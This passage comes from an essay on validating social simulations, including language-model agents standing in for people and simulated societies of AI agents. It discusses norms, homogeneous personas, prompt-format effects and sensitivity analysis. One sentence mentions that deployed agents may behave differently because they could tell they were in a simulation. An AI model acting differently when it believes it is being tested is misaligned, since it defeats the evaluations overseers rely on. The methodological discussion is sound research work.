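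The experiment shows that norms can matter more than the policy under test, but it is weaker evidence that ignoring norms leads to misleading policy advice. A modeller who ignored norms would presumably test the policy in the version without them, where every contact already has a value of 1. The policy would change nothing there, so the modeller would report no effect, which is also the result in the version with norms. The policy was also a small change, because only six of the 32 values for contact between children started below 1.

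Diallo and colleagues also tried halving every value below 1 and found no significant change in the total number of contacts. They conclude that including norms matters even if the values, which a single scholar estimated, are imprecise. But they report only contacts for this test, so the test doesn't show whether suspicion changed. They say they aren't defending the model's specific results.

A simulation that leaves out institutions can also mislead a designer. Larooij and Törnberg note that segregation in Schelling's model seems to result from residents' preferences, and that the model omits structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A designer who treated the model as a full account of a real city would look for a better rule for residents and overlook the possibility that the city needs a law regulating lenders.

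### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulations built on language models are often poorly tested, even though the models may make simulated agents less simplified by letting them talk, remember and give reasons without a programmer specifying every habit. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking judges whether the agents were believable. None did a sensitivity analysis to find out which assumptions drove its results, and most relied on a single run. In one simulated social network, agents copied an initial like or dislike as people do, but more strongly. The review dates from early 2025, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes validation methods as nascent.

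Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that an agent can play a role convincingly while making decisions in the wrong way. An agent playing a thrifty pensioner might talk about saving money but buy just as much when prices rise. Li and Tao also think that better agents wouldn't be enough, because the outcome depends on who sees what, who acts when and what consequences follow. Researchers often announce a new policy by writing it into the agents' prompts, which assumes that every agent has heard of it, but in a real city some residents might not learn about a rule for months.

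Language models also tend towards an "average persona". Li and colleagues, who studied altruism in simulated neighbourhoods, cite the explanation that models learn mainstream patterns in training and so behave similarly. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, most studies that checked found that simulated people vary less than real ones.

Too little variation among simulated agents can reverse a result even when their average is right. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 example of a riot applies equally well to breaking a rule. In a group of 100 people, one breaks the rule regardless of what others do, another breaks it once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up breaking it. The average person in this group waits for 49.5 others. If all 100 people had that same threshold, nobody would go first and everyone would comply.

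Studies that compare language models with real respondents are more encouraging. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, that means the model gets 68% right. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

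These impressive results support the view, which Li and Tao oppose, that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic societies. But the respondents answered questions individually, about a world they already knew. Choosing a rule requires predicting what people will do once they see others respond to it, and Park's agents matched people less well in economic games than in the survey.

Details that should make no difference can also change the outcome. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent's instructions described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but some used ordinary prose and others a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The largest gap between formats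 was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how GPT-5.2 agents saw the game's history had little effect on any of the main results.

The effect of presentation is especially hard to separate from the effect of content in research on written constitutions, because the rule itself is a text. The evolved constitution that outperformed "be helpful, be harmless, be honest" differed from it in layout and length as well as content. Rewriting those three principles in the evolved constitution's format would show how much the layout contributed.

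### When the simulated agents are the real ones

Many of these doubts disappear when the society to be governed consists of AI agents. A developer can simulate that society with the same model, instructions and tools it plans to deploy. If the deployed agents all behave alike, the simulated ones should too, so an average persona is no longer an error. The 76-point gap becomes a useful finding about how the deployed agents respond to the layout of their instructions.

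Using the deployed systems also weakens one of Grüne-Yanoff's objections. He argues that researchers could confirm people's behavioural rules only by running experiments in every relevant social environment, and that they would then no longer need a simulation. Software is much easier to test repeatedly than people are. A simulation is still useful after those tests because it can combine individual agents' responses into a group result, as in Flint and colleagues' word game.

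The simulation also has to model the agents' environment accurately. On the busy street, a simulation with exact copies of the deployed cars would still produce the wrong rule if it got the pedestrians wrong. Real agents will meet customers, fraudsters and other companies' agents, and a developer may not have access to those other agents. Wherever people deal with the agents, the Lucas critique applies again. The developer's own agents may also behave differently once deployed, either because the model has been updated since the test or because they could tell they were in a simulation.

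Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should study such societies in their own right instead of treating them as imitations of human ones. They propose four properties that a valid society of AI agents needs:

- Each agent has its own objective, which it can pursue even when this conflicts with the objectives of others or of the system.
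- Shared rules determine what agents may do, what they can see and what happens after a violation.
- The agents make most of their own decisions, unlike trading programs that carry out a fixed strategy.
- The population is large, and its members interact over a long period.

A team of agents that plan, write and review code for one project lacks the first property, because they all serve the same goal. Lee and colleagues think that no existing system fully has all four. Studies of competing sellers give agents conflicting objectives but often include only two agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a large population, but readers can't tell from its public posts how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users tell them to do.

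On this view, evidence about a rule should come from a controlled experiment in a society with all four properties. Researchers would turn each property into something they can adjust, such as how often a platform audits its agents, and vary it to trace what causes the behaviour. They would also have to stop agents from breaking the experiment. For example, a turn-taking system might work with a few agents but fail in a large population whose members flood the channel to get in first.

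A society that is "valid" in this sense can still be a poor model of a particular real one. The definition doesn't specify how closely a simulation must match the place where the rule will apply, or set a minimum size. Six agents are probably too few to represent a large online platform, but two could be exactly right for a market with two sellers. Sargent's standard handles both cases better because it ties accuracy to the model's purpose.

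### How to make a result more trustworthy

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds. For the busy street, it would show that "stop for anyone" is the better rule only if no more than 40 of the 180 people change their habits. This is more useful than being told only that the rule is better, because the city could then try to find out how many people would change.

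Ye and colleagues recommend stricter checks for stronger claims, so a researcher exploring an idea needs fewer checks than one recommending a policy. They also distinguish between changes that represent real social differences and changes that should be irrelevant. In their simulated social network, slightly increasing the tendency for like-minded agents to be connected raised the weighted share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. This sensitivity limits the kinds of network to which a conclusion applies. By contrast, if a conclusion changes because someone turned a paragraph into a list, it probably depends more on the program than on the society. Li and Tao likewise recommend negative controls, which are changes that should have no effect.

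Researchers also need enough runs. If societies survive 60% of the time under one rule and 50% under another, researchers need about 390 runs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance but can't correct a false assumption, so a simulation that wrongly treats pedestrians' habits as fixed would still favour the wrong rule after a million runs.

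Agreement between several models is reassuring only if they make different assumptions. Two models that both hold habits fixed can agree and both be wrong. One of the models should be as simple as possible, like the one that set the valley's population equal to the number of people it could feed. If the simple model does nearly as well as the simulation, the agents' rules add little.

Another check is to tune a rule in some environments and test it in others, as in the test that exposed the "contribute 10" constitution. Researchers could similarly fit the valley model to its first three centuries and check its predictions against the remaining two. This guards against fitting the model too closely to one period, but it doesn't answer the Lucas critique unless the held-out cases include a different rule. For the street, data from a town where drivers already stop for anyone would be more useful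 than another year of local records.

Eventually somebody has to try the rule on a small scale. Diallo and colleagues recommend validating a model both before and after introducing a policy, to see whether the simulated changes match the real ones. If only one car in 20 stopped for anyone, pedestrians couldn't rely on cars stopping and would keep using the crossing, so the trial would wrongly support the model with fixed habits. The city would do better to apply the rule to every car on a few randomly chosen streets and wait until people had got used to it. If those streets resembled the one in the example, the model with fixed habits would predict 5,100 seconds of lost time an hour, and the model in which people take the quickest way would predict 6,000.
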